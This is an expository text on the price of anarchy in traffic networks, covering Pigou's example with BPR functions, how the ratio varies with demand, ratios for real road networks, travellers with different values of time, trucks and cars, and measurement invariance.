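Pigou's two roads are more realistic if the narrow one follows the BPR function. Suppose the narrow road has a free-flow time of 10 minutes and a capacity of 1, and the wide road takes 15 minutes at any flow. The narrow road then takes 10 + 1.5x⁴ minutes at flow x.

At equilibrium, drivers fill the BPR road until it also takes 15 minutes. This requires 1.5x⁴ = 5, so x = 1.351, about a third more than capacity. At the optimum, the marginal time on the BPR road equals 15. The marginal time is the travel time plus four times the delay, or 10 + 7.5x⁴, so x = 0.904. The BPR road then takes 11 minutes, and a toll worth 4 minutes would keep the flow at that level.

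If demand is below 0.904, everyone takes the BPR road in both patterns and the ratio is 1. Between 0.904 and 1.351, selfish drivers all stay on the BPR road, while a planner would send any demand above 0.904 to the wide road. Once demand passes 1.351, additional drivers take the wide road in both patterns.

| Demand | Minutes per driver at equilibrium | Average minutes at the optimum | Ratio | Loss (total minutes) |
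|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.98 | 10.98 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.50 | 11.39 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 13.11 | 11.99 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| 1.351 | 15.00 | 12.33 | 1.22 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 15.00 | 13.19 | 1.14 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 15.00 | 14.64 | 1.02 | 3.61 |

The loss stays at 3.61 after the ratio peaks, because traffic equal to 0.904 of the BPR road's capacity could save 4 minutes per vehicle without changing anyone else's trip. If the capacity is 1,000 vehicles an hour, the loss is about 60 hours of driving every hour. A planner deciding whether a toll is worth its cost should look at this loss, because it doesn't shrink as the ratio falls.

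The peak ratio in the example equals the free-flow bound. At demand 1.351, free-flow time is two thirds of the equilibrium time on the BPR road, so the bound is 1/(1 − 0.535/3) = 1.217. Correa and colleagues used a pair of roads of this kind to show that their bound is the best possible without further assumptions.

### How the ratio changes with demand

Larger networks follow a similar course as demand grows. *Mechanisms that Govern how the Price of Anarchy varies with Travel Demand* (O'Hare, Connors and Watling, 2016) describes a ratio that starts at 1, varies unevenly over a middle range of demand and then declines towards 1. The paper attributes the uneven variation to changes in which routes are worth using.

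The two-road example has two such changes. The ratio starts to rise at 0.904, when the optimum first includes the wide road, and turns down sharply at 1.351, when selfish drivers first use it. In general, a new route at the optimum makes the ratio higher than it would otherwise be, and a new route at equilibrium bends it downwards.

Routes can also drop out of use as demand grows, which has the opposite effects. In one of O'Hare and colleagues' examples, drivers leave the same origin for two destinations and can share a road that leads towards both. As traffic to one destination grows, the shared road fills up, and a planner eventually sends all the drivers for the other destination along their own direct road. When those drivers choose selfishly, they also abandon the shared road, but only at a higher demand.

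O'Hare and colleagues also proved a rule that connects the equilibrium and the optimum when all roads have the same power, as BPR roads do. The marginal time includes the delay five times, and multiplying the flow by 1.495 raises the ordinary travel time to the same value, since 1.495⁴ = 5. The optimum for any demand is therefore the equilibrium for 1.495 times that demand, with every flow divided by 1.495. So the optimum starts using each new route at 0.669 times the demand at which selfish drivers do. In the example, that demand is 0.669 × 1.351 = 0.904.

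They checked the rule on Sioux Falls, a simplified map of the South Dakota city with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links that researchers have long used as a test case. As demand between one pair of junctions grew, the set of links in use changed 17 times, and each change came at a lower demand in the optimum than in the equilibrium, by the predicted factor.

*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) studies intermediate levels of demand between a single origin and destination. When travel times are straight-line functions of traffic, the equilibrium routes change at a finite number of demand levels, though that number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Between two consecutive changes, the price of anarchy either moves in one direction or falls and then rises, so it can peak only at a demand where the routes change. With other travel-time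 functions, there can be infinitely many such demands.

### Very light and very heavy traffic

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that, on any network with polynomial travel times, the ratio approaches 1 as demand shrinks to zero and as it grows without limit. The theorem assumes that all trips grow in the same proportion. In light traffic the ratio is exactly 1 on BPR roads with a common power, and on any network where each origin-destination pair has a single quickest route when the roads are empty.

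The reason is easiest to see when all roads have the same power. In heavy traffic, free-flow times are negligible beside the delays, so the marginal time on every BPR road is close to five times its travel time. The equilibrium is therefore nearly optimal, for the same reason that it is exactly optimal when every road takes ax hours.

How fast the ratio falls as demand grows depends on the alternative roads. In the two-road example, the excess over 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/demand, because the wide road never clogs. If the wide road is instead a BPR road with a free-flow time of 15 minutes and a capacity of 1, the ratio is about 1.09 at demand 2 and only about two millionths above 1 at demand 10. O'Hare and colleagues found the same rapid decline on the Sioux Falls network, where the excess fell roughly as 1/demand⁸. But at demand 10 each of the two BPR roads carries about five times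 its capacity, and the formula gives a trip time of 19 hours. The limit is mathematically correct, but the BPR function is not reliable at such high levels of traffic.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that in heavy traffic, rerouting and tolls improve little on leaving drivers alone. The savings are small as a share of total travel time, but the total loss can grow even as the price of anarchy falls. Suppose one road takes x minutes and another takes x² minutes, where x is the traffic on that road. At a demand of 100, the price of anarchy is 1.008 and the loss is 73 minutes. At a demand of 10,000, the price of anarchy is 1.0009 and the loss is about 87,000 minutes.

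The theorem also fails for some travel-time functions that look well behaved. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with three parallel roads, whose travel times are x^d (1 + ½ sin(log x)), x^d and x^d (1 + ½ cos(log x)). All three rise smoothly, and for d of at least 2 they curve upwards, as congestion functions normally do. But which road is fastest at a given flow keeps changing, however light or heavy the traffic. As demand varies, the ratio goes up and down between two values above 1.

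Uneven growth in demand can have a similar effect even with simple functions. For example, traffic on Pigou's roads could stay fixed at 1 while traffic on a separate road elsewhere, which takes no time to travel, grows without limit. Total demand then also grows without limit, but the ratio stays at 4/3.

### Many origins and destinations at once

In a real city, demand can grow between some places while it shrinks between others, so a single number cannot describe it. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, treat the ratio as a function of the demands for all origin–destination pairs. They prove, for a class of travel-time functions that includes the BPR function, that the ratio changes smoothly except on a set with zero volume in the space of these demands. At these exceptions the ratio has a kink, a sudden change of slope, like the one at 1.351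 in the two-road example. With straight-line travel times, the exceptions lie on finitely many flat pieces that divide the space into regions. Within each region the same routes stay in use at equilibrium, and the ratio is highest somewhere on the region's edge.

One of their examples has three places, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take x minutes when x travellers use them, and a direct road from A to C takes x + 90. Suppose 30 travellers go from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. At equilibrium, the 15 all go through B. Each leg then carries 45 travellers, so their trip takes 90 minutes, the same as on the empty direct road, and the total for all travellers is 4,050 minutes. A planner would send the 15 along the direct road. They would take 105 minutes each, but the other 60 travellers would take 30 minutes instead of 45. The total would be 3,375 minutes,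 so the ratio of the two totals is 1.2. With any more demand, some A-to-C travellers would use the direct road at equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues also computed the ratio for Sioux Falls, which has 528 origin–destination pairs. With a straight-line version of the BPR function, the routes used at the optimum changed at 247 demand levels as all demand was scaled up together. The routes used at equilibrium made a matching change at exactly twice each of those levels, so the factor is 2 for the straight-line function instead of 1.495.

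They then returned to the usual BPR function and increased only the traffic from junction 10 to junction 16. They found two kinks close together. Drivers making that trip caused neither, since they used the same direct road throughout. At the first kink, drivers from junction 4 to junction 16 stopped using one of their routes. At the second, drivers from junction 10 to junction 7 began using an extra one. A planner who looks only at the trips that are growing could therefore miss why the ratio changes.

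### Ratios for real road networks

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues put the ratio for Sioux Falls at about 1.005 for the median level of traffic, using BPR-type functions and allowing each origin-destination pair only its five shortest routes. Roocroft and colleagues collected results for other places, and the table gives most of these along with their own.

| Network | Published | Source of the traffic figures | Ratio |
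|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, New York and London | 2008 | Invented demand between one pair of places in each city | 1.24 to 1.30 |
| Santiago, Anaheim and Chicago | 2017 | Existing trip tables, scaled up and down | 1.06 to 1.09 |
| Singapore | 2017 | Recorded journeys of commuting students | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 2018 | Mobile phone data | 1 to 2.3 |
| Beijing | 2021 | Invented demand between varying numbers of pairs | 1 |
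| England's main roads | 2025 | Road sensors, September 2018 to August 2019 | 1.0011 to 1.0015 |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. For Boston, New York and London, Youn and co-authors used a power of 10 instead of 4, and their figures are peaks over all levels of demand, not values for a normal day. They are still far below 3.5, the worst-case ratio for that power. The Singapore figure is an upper estimate, so the true ratio should be lower. For Massachusetts, where the monthly average was 1.5, Zhang and co-authors compared the optimum with observed traffic, not with a computed equilibrium. Anything that keeps drivers from choosing their quickest routes therefore also affects that ratio, which may partly explain why it is so much higher than the others.

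The English study is the newest of these, though its data are from before the pandemic. Roocroft and colleagues used only sensor readings to estimate how many people travel between each pair of places on weekday mornings, middays and evenings. They computed the equilibrium and the optimum with their fitted BPR functions. The morning total was 87,797 hours at equilibrium and 87,662 at the optimum, a saving of 135 hours, or 0.15 per cent. The model's morning equilibrium total was 7.8 per cent below the total they derived from the sensors. That error is about 50 times the saving, but much of it probably cancels in the ratio of the equilibrium and optimum totals, because both come from the same model.

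Roocroft and colleagues attribute the low ratio partly to long free-flow times, which are much longer than any time that rerouting could save on a motorway trip. Averaging traffic over four to six hours also smooths out the peaks, when the loss would be greatest. And 90 of the 278 links are the only way to reach some part of the network, so a planner cannot reroute traffic away from them. Without those links, the ratio rises only to between 1.0015 and 1.0021. The model also leaves out smaller roads, which give drivers more alternatives, so the 1.0015 figure applies only to England's main roads.

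The national saving is small, but some local changes are larger. On the 24 links around Birmingham, total time at equilibrium is 1.5 to 2.6 per cent higher than under the national optimum. But the middle region as a whole, which includes Birmingham, loses time, while the north gains the most, especially in the morning. The middle region also has the highest average external cost of the three, so its drivers would pay the highest tolls under a scheme that charged for external costs, yet they would gain the least time.

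## Travellers who value time differently

Every ratio so far counts all hours equally, but drivers don't value them equally. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* (Farokhi, Krichene and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2001 survey in which Stockholm drivers valued a minute at 3.30 kronor on business trips, 0.98 on trips to work or school and 0.19 on other trips. Without tolls, these differences don't change the equilibrium. But total cost can then mean either the total hours or what those hours are worth to the drivers, and a price of anarchy can be calculated for each.

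### Classes and generalised cost

A traveller class is a group of travellers who weigh time against money in the same way. Its value of time, α, is the money that a member would pay to save one unit of time. For that class, the generalised cost of a route is

α × travel time + money paid on the route.

Suppose a toll road costs 20 kronor and saves 10 minutes. The saving is worth 33 kronor to the Stockholm business traveller, about 10 to the commuter and about 2 to the others, so only the business traveller takes the toll road. Dividing a cost in kronor by α converts it to minutes, which makes the toll equivalent to 6 minutes for the business traveller, 20 for the commuter and 105 for the others. Each traveller ranks the routes in the same order in either unit.

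A truck slows the traffic behind it more than a car does, whereas a traveller's value of time changes only what a minute is worth to that traveller. For now, the travel time on a link depends only on the total flow and is the same for everyone on it. Trucks need a different model, which comes at the end of the section.

### Equilibrium with several classes

Guo and Yang (2009), in *User Heterogeneity and Bi-criteria System Optimum*, set out the standard model, in which each class has a fixed demand between each origin and destination. A traffic pattern is an equilibrium if every route a class uses has the lowest generalised cost for that class. Two classes making the same trip can therefore take different routes, with the richer one perhaps on the toll road.

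The sum of areas from the single-class model needs one more term. Write u for the toll on a link and fₘ for the flow of class m on it. The equilibrium minimises

Σ ∫₀ᶠ t(z) dz + Σ Σₘ (u/αₘ) × fₘ,

where the first sum runs over links and the second over links and classes. The argument is the same as for one class, with generalised cost in minutes in place of travel time.

The usual condition for the equilibrium to minimise a single sum is that the classes of travellers affect each other's costs equally. When the classes value time differently, this condition holds if costs are measured in minutes but fails if they are measured in money. Suppose two classes value an hour at 1 and at 3. An extra driver from either class delays everybody on the link by the same number of minutes, but the delay costs a high-value driver three times as much money as a low-value one. A low-value driver therefore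 imposes three times as much cost on a high-value driver as the reverse. The equilibrium itself is the same in both units.

Guo and Yang proved that, if travel times strictly rise with traffic, every equilibrium has the same total flow on each link, the same total minutes and the same total money. The classes can still be divided differently among the links. For example, if two identical free roads each carry half the traffic, it makes no difference to anyone which class uses which road.

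Without tolls, the value of time does not affect route choice, because every class looks for the quickest route. The equilibrium is therefore the same as for identical travellers. The fewest possible total minutes also does not depend on how travellers value time, so the bounds already given, such as 4/3 for straight-line functions and 2.15 for BPR roads, still hold for total minutes.

### Total minutes and total money

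Total minutes are the sum of f × t(f) over the links, as before. Total money weights each class by its value of time:

Σ (Σₘ αₘ × fₘ) × t(f).

Total money, like total minutes, leaves out tolls. Guo and Yang think total money is the better measure economically, while engineers traditionally use total minutes. Guo and Yang add that total minutes roughly track vehicle emissions, though shorter travel times can sometimes raise emissions. Total money gives more weight to people with higher incomes, who tend to pay more to save time.

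In Pigou's example, one road always takes an hour and the narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of the traffic on it. If there is no toll, and half the travellers value an hour at 1 and half at 3, then at equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour. The average cost in money is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.

For any share x of travellers on the narrow road, the money cost is lowest when high-value travellers get places there first. The average cost is then 2 − 3x + 3x² while x is at most 1/2, and 1 + x² after that. Over these ranges, both expressions are lowest at x = 1/2, where the cost is 1.25. At this optimum, the high-value half takes the narrow road and the low-value half spends an hour on the wide one.

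| Traffic pattern | Average minutes | Average cost in money | Equilibrium cost in money ÷ this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the narrow road (equilibrium) | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Half on each road, high-value class on the narrow one | 45 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Half on each road, classes mixed evenly | 45 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Half on each road, low-value class on the narrow one | 45 | 1.75 | 1.14 |

Measured in minutes, the price of anarchy is 60/45 = 4/3, whichever half of the travellers takes the narrow road in the optimum. Measured in money, it is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The ratio is higher in money because selfish routing also fails to give the faster trip to the travellers who value time most.

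The effect of adding one traveller to the narrow road shows why the sorting matters. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* gives the external cost in money as the slope of the travel-time function times the value-weighted flow, which is the sum of each class's flow times its value of time. At the optimum this is 1 × 3/2 = 1.5. A high-value traveller who moves to the narrow road saves half an hour, worth 1.5 to them, which equals the external cost. A low-value traveller values the same saving at only 0.5, so the move costs the other travellers three times what the mover gains.

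### When the two optima conflict

In this example the same pattern happens to minimise both total time and total cost in money. If only a quarter of the travellers value an hour at 3, the cheapest pattern in money reserves the narrow road for them alone. Their trips take 15 minutes, but the average trip takes 48.75 minutes, against 45 when the traffic splits evenly. The average cost in money is 0.94, against 1 for the best even split, so a planner has to choose which total to minimise.

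The conflict between minimising time and minimising money can be much sharper. In a network that Guo and Yang constructed, each of two groups of drivers can use a shared bottleneck or take its own detour. The first group has 2.6 units of traffic, values a minute at 1 and has a detour of 40 minutes. The second has 2 units, values a minute at 4 and has a detour of 25 minutes. To minimise total minutes, the planner sends the first group through the bottleneck, because its detour is longer. To minimise the total cost in money, the planner sends the second group through.

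| | Total minutes | Total money |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum in minutes | 73.0 | 223.0 |
| Optimum in money | 112.8 | 139.2 |
| Equilibrium without tolls | 115.0 | 265.0 |

Minimising total money therefore takes 1.55 times as many minutes as necessary, and minimising total minutes costs 1.60 times as much money as necessary. At the equilibrium without tolls, the bottleneck fills until every trip takes 25 minutes, and the price of anarchy is 1.57 in minutes and 1.90 in money.

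Guo and Yang also proved a limit on this conflict. For every network and every increasing travel-time function, the product of the two factors is at most the highest average value of time among origin-destination pairs, divided by the lowest value of time of any class. In their example, the factors are 1.55 and 1.60, so the product is about 2.5, and the limit is 4.

Total money is also harder to minimise. It isn't a convex function of the class flows, so a step-by-step method such as Frank–Wolfe may stop at a pattern that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* uses Frank–Wolfe in its study of Zurich, so the optimum it finds in money for several classes isn't guaranteed to be the true minimum.

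In *The multi-class, multi-criteria traffic network equilibrium and systems optimum problem*, Yang and Huang (2004) examined whether charging every traveller the same toll on a given link could bring about the optimum, measured in either time or money. Guo and Yang report that it can, and extend the result to every compromise between the two optima at which neither total can fall without the other rising. The planner needn't know who values time highly. Travellers with a high value of time pay for the quicker routes, and for any given flows on the links, this sorting yields the lowest total cost in money.

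The result weakens slightly if people can also stay at home. In *Bi-Criteria System Optimum Traffic Assignment in Networks With Continuous Value of Time*, Wang and Huang (2013) recall their earlier finding that uniform tolls then support every compromise except the optimum in minutes. The natural toll for that optimum would charge each driver for the delay they cause others, at that driver's own value of time, which Wang and Huang call unrealistic.

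### No upper limit in money

When travel time is valued in money, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large, even on Pigou's two roads. Suppose a small share e of the travellers value an hour at 1/e and the rest value it at almost nothing. At equilibrium everyone spends an hour on the narrow road, which costs the first group e × 1/e = 1 in total and the rest almost nothing.

A planner can leave only the high-value travellers on the narrow road. Their trips then take e hours, so their total loss falls from 1 to e. The others spend an hour on the wide road, as long as before, and still lose practically nothing. The ratio of the selfish total to the optimal total approaches 1/e. If one traveller in a hundred cares about time, the ratio is close to 100.

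Such extreme preferences are unlikely, so it helps to know how the ratio grows when they are milder. Let a share h of the travellers value an hour k times as much as the others, whose value is 1. The average cost at equilibrium is 1 + (k − 1)h. If the high-value class has the narrow road to itself, the cost is kh² + 1 − h, and this is the optimum as long as h is between 1/(k + 1) and 1/2. The ratio of the two costs is largest when h = 1/(1 + √k), where it equals

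(1 + √k)² / (1 + 2√k).

With k = 1 this is 4/3 again.

| Higher value of time ÷ lower value | Share of high-value travellers that makes the ratio largest | Largest ratio in money on Pigou's roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.33 |
| 3 | 37% | 1.67 |
| 17.4 | 19% | 2.86 |
| 100 | 9% | 5.76 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50.8 |

The third row compares Stockholm's business trips with its "other" trips. For large k the ratio is about √k/2, so it grows without limit but much more slowly than k.

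### The step of the 4/3 proof that fails

The proof of the 4/3 bound starts from the fact that, with travel times frozen at equilibrium, no other pattern would be quicker. That part survives. Each class is on its quickest routes, so its total time can only rise if it moves, and multiplying by its value of time doesn't change that. Let F be the value-weighted flow on a link at equilibrium and G the value-weighted flow at the optimum in money. Then

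Σ F × t(f) ≤ Σ G × t(f) = Σ G × t(g) + Σ G × (t(f) − t(g)).

The last sum, the cross term, causes the difficulty. For identical travellers, a link with slope a contributes a × g(f − g), which is limited because a large g makes f − g small. With several classes, the link contributes a × G(f − g), where G is weighted by money and f − g counts vehicles. A few travellers who value time highly can make G large while g stays small, so f − g need not be small.

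On the narrow road of the two-class example, F = 2, G = 3/2, f = 1 and g = 1/2. The cross term is 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is three eighths of the equilibrium cost of 2. This is above the earlier limit of a quarter and gives the ratio found above, 1/(1 − 3/8) = 1.6. In the extreme example, G stays at 1 while g shrinks to e, so the cross term is 1 − e, nearly the whole equilibrium cost. If every link had the same mix of classes in both patterns, G would be proportional to g and the 4/3 bound would hold again, as in the evenly mixed row of the first table, where the ratio is 1.33.

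The comparison with twice the traffic fails for the same reason. In the extreme example, doubling every class and giving the narrow road to the high-value travellers gives a cost of 2e × 1/e × 2e = 4e, which is less than the equilibrium cost of 1 when e is below 1/4. No fixed multiple of the traffic is enough, because multiplying demand by n gives a cost of n²e, which is less than 1 when e is below 1/n².

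A weaker bound survives if the spread of values is limited. At an untolled equilibrium, everyone making the same trip spends the same time, so total money is at most the highest average value of time for any trip, multiplied by total minutes. In every pattern, total money is at least the lowest value of time multiplied by total minutes. Combining these facts with the 4/3 bound in minutes gives

ratio in money ≤ 4/3 × (highest average value of time ÷ lowest value of time).

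For the two-class example the bound is 4/3 × 2 = 2.67, well above the actual 1.6. For BPR roads, 2.15 replaces 4/3.

### Published bounds with tolls

Most research on the price of anarchy with several values of time includes tolls, because without them the classes behave alike. Han and Yang (2008), in *The multi-class, multi-criterion traffic equilibrium and the efficiency of congestion pricing*, assumed a finite number of classes and tolls that need not be ideal. They derived separate bounds for total minutes and total money, both with and without tolls counted as a cost. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2012), in *The bound of price of anarchy for multi-class and multi-criteria traffic equilibrium*, also assumed a finite number of classes but measured cost only in money, and their bounds use three additional parameters.

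The example with the share e shows that a money bound cannot depend only on the steepness of the travel-time functions. *Bounding efficiency loss of multiclass stochastic user equilibrium traffic assignment* reaches a compatible conclusion for a different kind of equilibrium, in which travellers choose routes partly at random. Its upper bounds, in both minutes and money, depend on travellers' socio-economic characteristics as well as on the travel-time functions.

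Results are more encouraging when total cost is measured in minutes. *Analysis of Price of Anarchy in Traffic Networks With Heterogeneous Price-Sensitivity Populations* (2015) assumes a single origin and destination, groups of drivers that respond differently to prices, and tolls proportional to the external cost. The ratio compares total travel times, so the value of time affects only how drivers react to the tolls. With two groups and two routes, suitable tolls can always bring the ratio down to 1. With more groups or routes, the paper gives conditions on the mix of price sensitivities under which this also holds.

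A mix of preferences can also improve or worsen the outcome by itself. *When Does Diversity of Agent Preferences Improve Outcomes in Selfish Routing?* studies travellers who trade off two criteria, such as time and money, and identifies the networks where this mix always improves the outcome and those where it sometimes worsens it.

### Trucks and cars

Vehicles that slow each other unequally complicate the problem even when all travellers value time equally. The transport theorist Stella Dafermos studied this case in 1972. In her model, the travel time on a link depends on the flow of each type of vehicle and can differ between types.

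Suppose a truck slows a hilly road as much as three cars do, and a flat road only as much as one car does. There is one unit of cars and one of trucks. With T trucks and C cars on a road, the trip takes 3T + C hours if the road is hilly and T + C hours if it is flat. If all the cars take the hilly road and all the trucks take the flat one, every trip lasts an hour and nobody gains by switching. If instead half the trucks take the hilly road and everyone else takes the flat one, the trip lasts 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 hours on the hilly road and 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours on the flat one, so again nobody gains by switching.

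Both patterns are equilibria, but one has a total of 2 hours and the other a total of 3. Equilibria cannot have different totals when there is a single type of vehicle, or when classes differ only in their value of time. The optimum is 2 hours, and the price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, so it is 1.5. That is above 4/3 even though every travel time is a straight-line function. The proof fails at the same step as before, because the delay depends on 3T + C, while the flow of people delayed is T + C.

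Kapoor and Shin (2014), in *Price of Anarchy in Networks with Heterogeneous Latency Functions*, give general bounds for total delay. They measure how unequal the effects are by a_max, the largest coefficient in the travel-time functions after scaling so that no coefficient is below 1. For straight-line functions where all types take the same time on a link, the ratio is at most 2 × a_max. The hills example has a_max = 3, so the bound is 6.

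They also show that this bound is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. Take two roads and two types of vehicle, one unit of each, where each type slows one of the roads a times as much as the other type does. If each type takes the road it slows more, every trip takes a hours, and the other road is no quicker. If the types swap roads, every trip takes 1 hour. The ratio is a, half the bound.

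If the types also take different times on the same link, the bound for straight-line functions becomes k²N²a_max² + 2, where k is the number of types and N, the largest number of terms in any travel-time function, is at most k + 1. For two types and a_max = 3, this can be as high as 326. Kapoor and Shin do not show that any network comes close to this bound, so a planner learns little from it except that the ratio is finite.

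With other polynomials, the price of anarchy may be unbounded. In one of Kapoor and Shin's examples, one road takes f₁f₂ + f₂² hours and the other takes f₁f₂ + f₁², with one unit of each type. The optimum puts type 1 alone on the first road and type 2 alone on the second, and every trip takes no time. If the types swap roads, every trip takes an hour and nobody gains by changing road. The example requires that vehicles of one type can have a road to themselves without delaying each other, which does not happen in real traffic.

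Farokhi and colleagues study a broader kind of cost. Trucks save fuel by driving close together in a platoon, so a truck driver may prefer a road with more trucks on it, while a car driver cares only about delay. They prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, even if there is no sum for it to minimise. They also prove that, for two types and straight-line costs, the ratio is at most 2 if such a sum exists and is convex. The equilibrium on the hilly and flat roads stays within that limit, but the classical condition for the sum fails on the hilly road because a truck there delays a car three times as much as a car delays a truck.

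Blocq and Orda (2016), in *How Good is Bargained Routing?*, consider companies that each split a large amount of traffic over parallel links and don't all try to optimise the same thing. The price of anarchy can then be unbounded. They argue that it is the wrong measure for such users, propose another called the price of heterogeneity, and prove an upper bound on it.

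## What a ratio of costs assumes about measurement

The price of anarchy is one total cost divided by another. Such a ratio is meaningful only if cost has a real zero, as length and weight do. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10. Adding up travellers' costs also requires a common unit. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* argues that these costs often lack a real zero, a common unit or both, and that the ratio can therefore change when nothing about the traffic has changed.

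Travellers choose by comparing the routes open to them, so if every route costs a traveller 10 more, or if all of that traveller's costs double, the cheapest route is still the cheapest. The equilibrium therefore depends only on the differences between each traveller's route costs, measured on that traveller's own scale. If behaviour and options stay the same, a measure of how inefficient the behaviour is should stay the same too. The standard ratio does not meet this requirement, as the calculations below show. The claim about behaviour follows from the definition of an equilibrium, at least for a fixed number of trips. The requirement is a judgement about what the measure is for, and it is the part of the argument that a defender of the standard ratio can reject.

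Analysts sometimes write the same costs down differently because they don't know them well enough. Comfort, crowding and a feeling of safety are hard to put into numbers, and even records of walking and waiting times contain errors that can act like an unknown constant. In other cases the planner knows the costs and chooses which to count, for example by leaving out delays that drivers met before they reached the roads in question.

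### An access road before Pigou's roads

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* puts a road with a fixed travel time in front of two parallel roads. The effect is easy to compute on Pigou's pair, with 1 hour on the wide road and x hours on the narrow one. Let every driver first spend b hours on the access road, however much traffic it carries. This adds b to both routes, so all the drivers still choose the narrow road and a planner would still split them evenly. The ratio becomes

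(1 + b) ÷ (3/4 + b).

| What the model counts | Average minutes at equilibrium | Average minutes at the optimum | Ratio | Loss per driver (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two roads only (b = 0) | 60 | 45 | 1.333 | 15 |
| Also an access road of 1 hour | 120 | 105 | 1.143 | 15 |
| Also an access road of 9 hours | 600 | 585 | 1.026 | 15 |
| Only the time beyond the first 30 minutes | 30 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

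The access times can differ between drivers. If half the drivers live beside the junction and the rest live an hour away, the average access time is half an hour and the ratio is 1.2, although everyone still chooses between the same two roads.

The last row moves the zero in the other direction and gives a ratio of 2, above the limit of 4/3 for straight-line travel times. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires that no road take less than zero time when empty. Counting from 30 minutes gives the narrow road a time of x − 1/2, which is negative for small x. The bound therefore depends on a fixed zero, just as the ratio for a single network does.

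On real roads, free-flow time lowers the ratio as the access road does, which is partly why Roocroft and colleagues found a morning ratio of only 1.0015 on England's main roads. If they had also counted a fixed time for getting to the motorway, the ratio would have been lower still, but the possible saving would have remained 135 hours.

All this assumes that the number of trips is fixed. If people can stay at home, some will do so when every route takes an hour longer, and the invariance argument no longer applies.

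### One player's unit

Changing the unit for everyone leaves the ratio the same, but changing it for only one person can change the ratio, as Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) show with a two-player game in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*. Each player chooses action A or B and wants a high payoff. The table reproduces their payoffs. Each player gets more from B whatever the other does, so both choose B and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both chose A.

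| Actions (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs | Sum | Sum with player 1's payoff tripled | Product | Product with player 1's payoff tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| B, A | 4, 1 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| A, B | 1, 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| B, B (equilibrium) | 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Best ÷ equilibrium | | 3/2 | 13/8 | 9/4 | 9/4 |

With payoffs instead of costs, the price of anarchy is the best total divided by the total at equilibrium. Tripling player 1's payoffs changes neither player's choice, but it raises the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. It also moves the optimum to the outcome whose original payoffs were 4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Doubling player 1's payoffs would have left the ratio at 3/2, and as the factor grows, the ratio approaches 2.

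Shifting costs, or changing a unit that all players share, preserves both the equilibrium and the optimum. But when the planner adds up the payoffs, changing only one player's unit can change the optimum, as this game shows. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* says that rescaling costs preserves the optimum, which is false in this case.

Multiplying the payoffs instead of adding them gives a ratio of 9/4 both before and after one player's payoffs are tripled, because the tripling also triples every product. (The geometric mean, the square root of the product, gives 3/2 both times.) The ratio still depends on where zero is set, because if player 1's payoffs all rise by 1, the ratio of products falls from 9/4 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore measure payoffs from a baseline in which the players get nothing.

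The case for allowing a separate unit for each player comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory of choice under risk, in which payoffs describe how a person chooses between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain payoff of 3 and an even chance of 2 or 4. If we triple every payoff and add 10, the choice is between a certain 19 and an even chance of 16 or 22, and the person is still indifferent. A person's choices therefore determine their payoffs only up to a choice of unit and zero, and don't determine how one person's unit compares with another's.

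The same problem arises in traffic whenever travellers value time differently. With two classes on Pigou's roads, one valuing an hour at 1 and the other at 3, the price of anarchy was 4/3 in minutes and 1.6 in money. Converting minutes to money multiplies each class's costs by its own factor, as tripling did in the game.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, worked out which calculations still mean something when costs have arbitrary zeros. They let each person's cost shift by its own constant, while everyone shares one unit, which may also change. Under such a change, each total cost becomes

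a × (old total) + B,

where a is the change of unit and B is the sum of the individual shifts. Subtracting one total from another removes B, and dividing one difference by another removes a. So a ratio of differences, such as

(total for X − total for Z) ÷ (total for Y − total for Z),

has the same value whatever the unit and the zeros. If X and Y both cost less than Z, it gives the gain from moving from Z to X as a multiple of the gain from moving from Z to Y.

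They also proved the converse. Any formula that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and whose value never depends on the unit or the zeros, must be built from ratios of differences. In the proof, they write each total w as the pair (w, 1), so that a change of unit and zero becomes multiplication by a matrix. By a theorem of classical invariant theory, the quantities left unchanged by all such multiplications are built from ratios of determinants, and the determinant of the pairs (w, 1) and (v, 1) is the difference w − v.

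A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion for any formula. Suppose three outcomes have totals of 100, 60 and 45. Because the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, we can rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the middle one is 1. The highest is then (100 − 45)/(60 − 45), or about 3.67. A formula that doesn't depend on the zero or the unit must give the same result for (100, 60, 45) as for (3.67, 1, 0), so its value can depend only on the 3.67, which is a ratio of differences.

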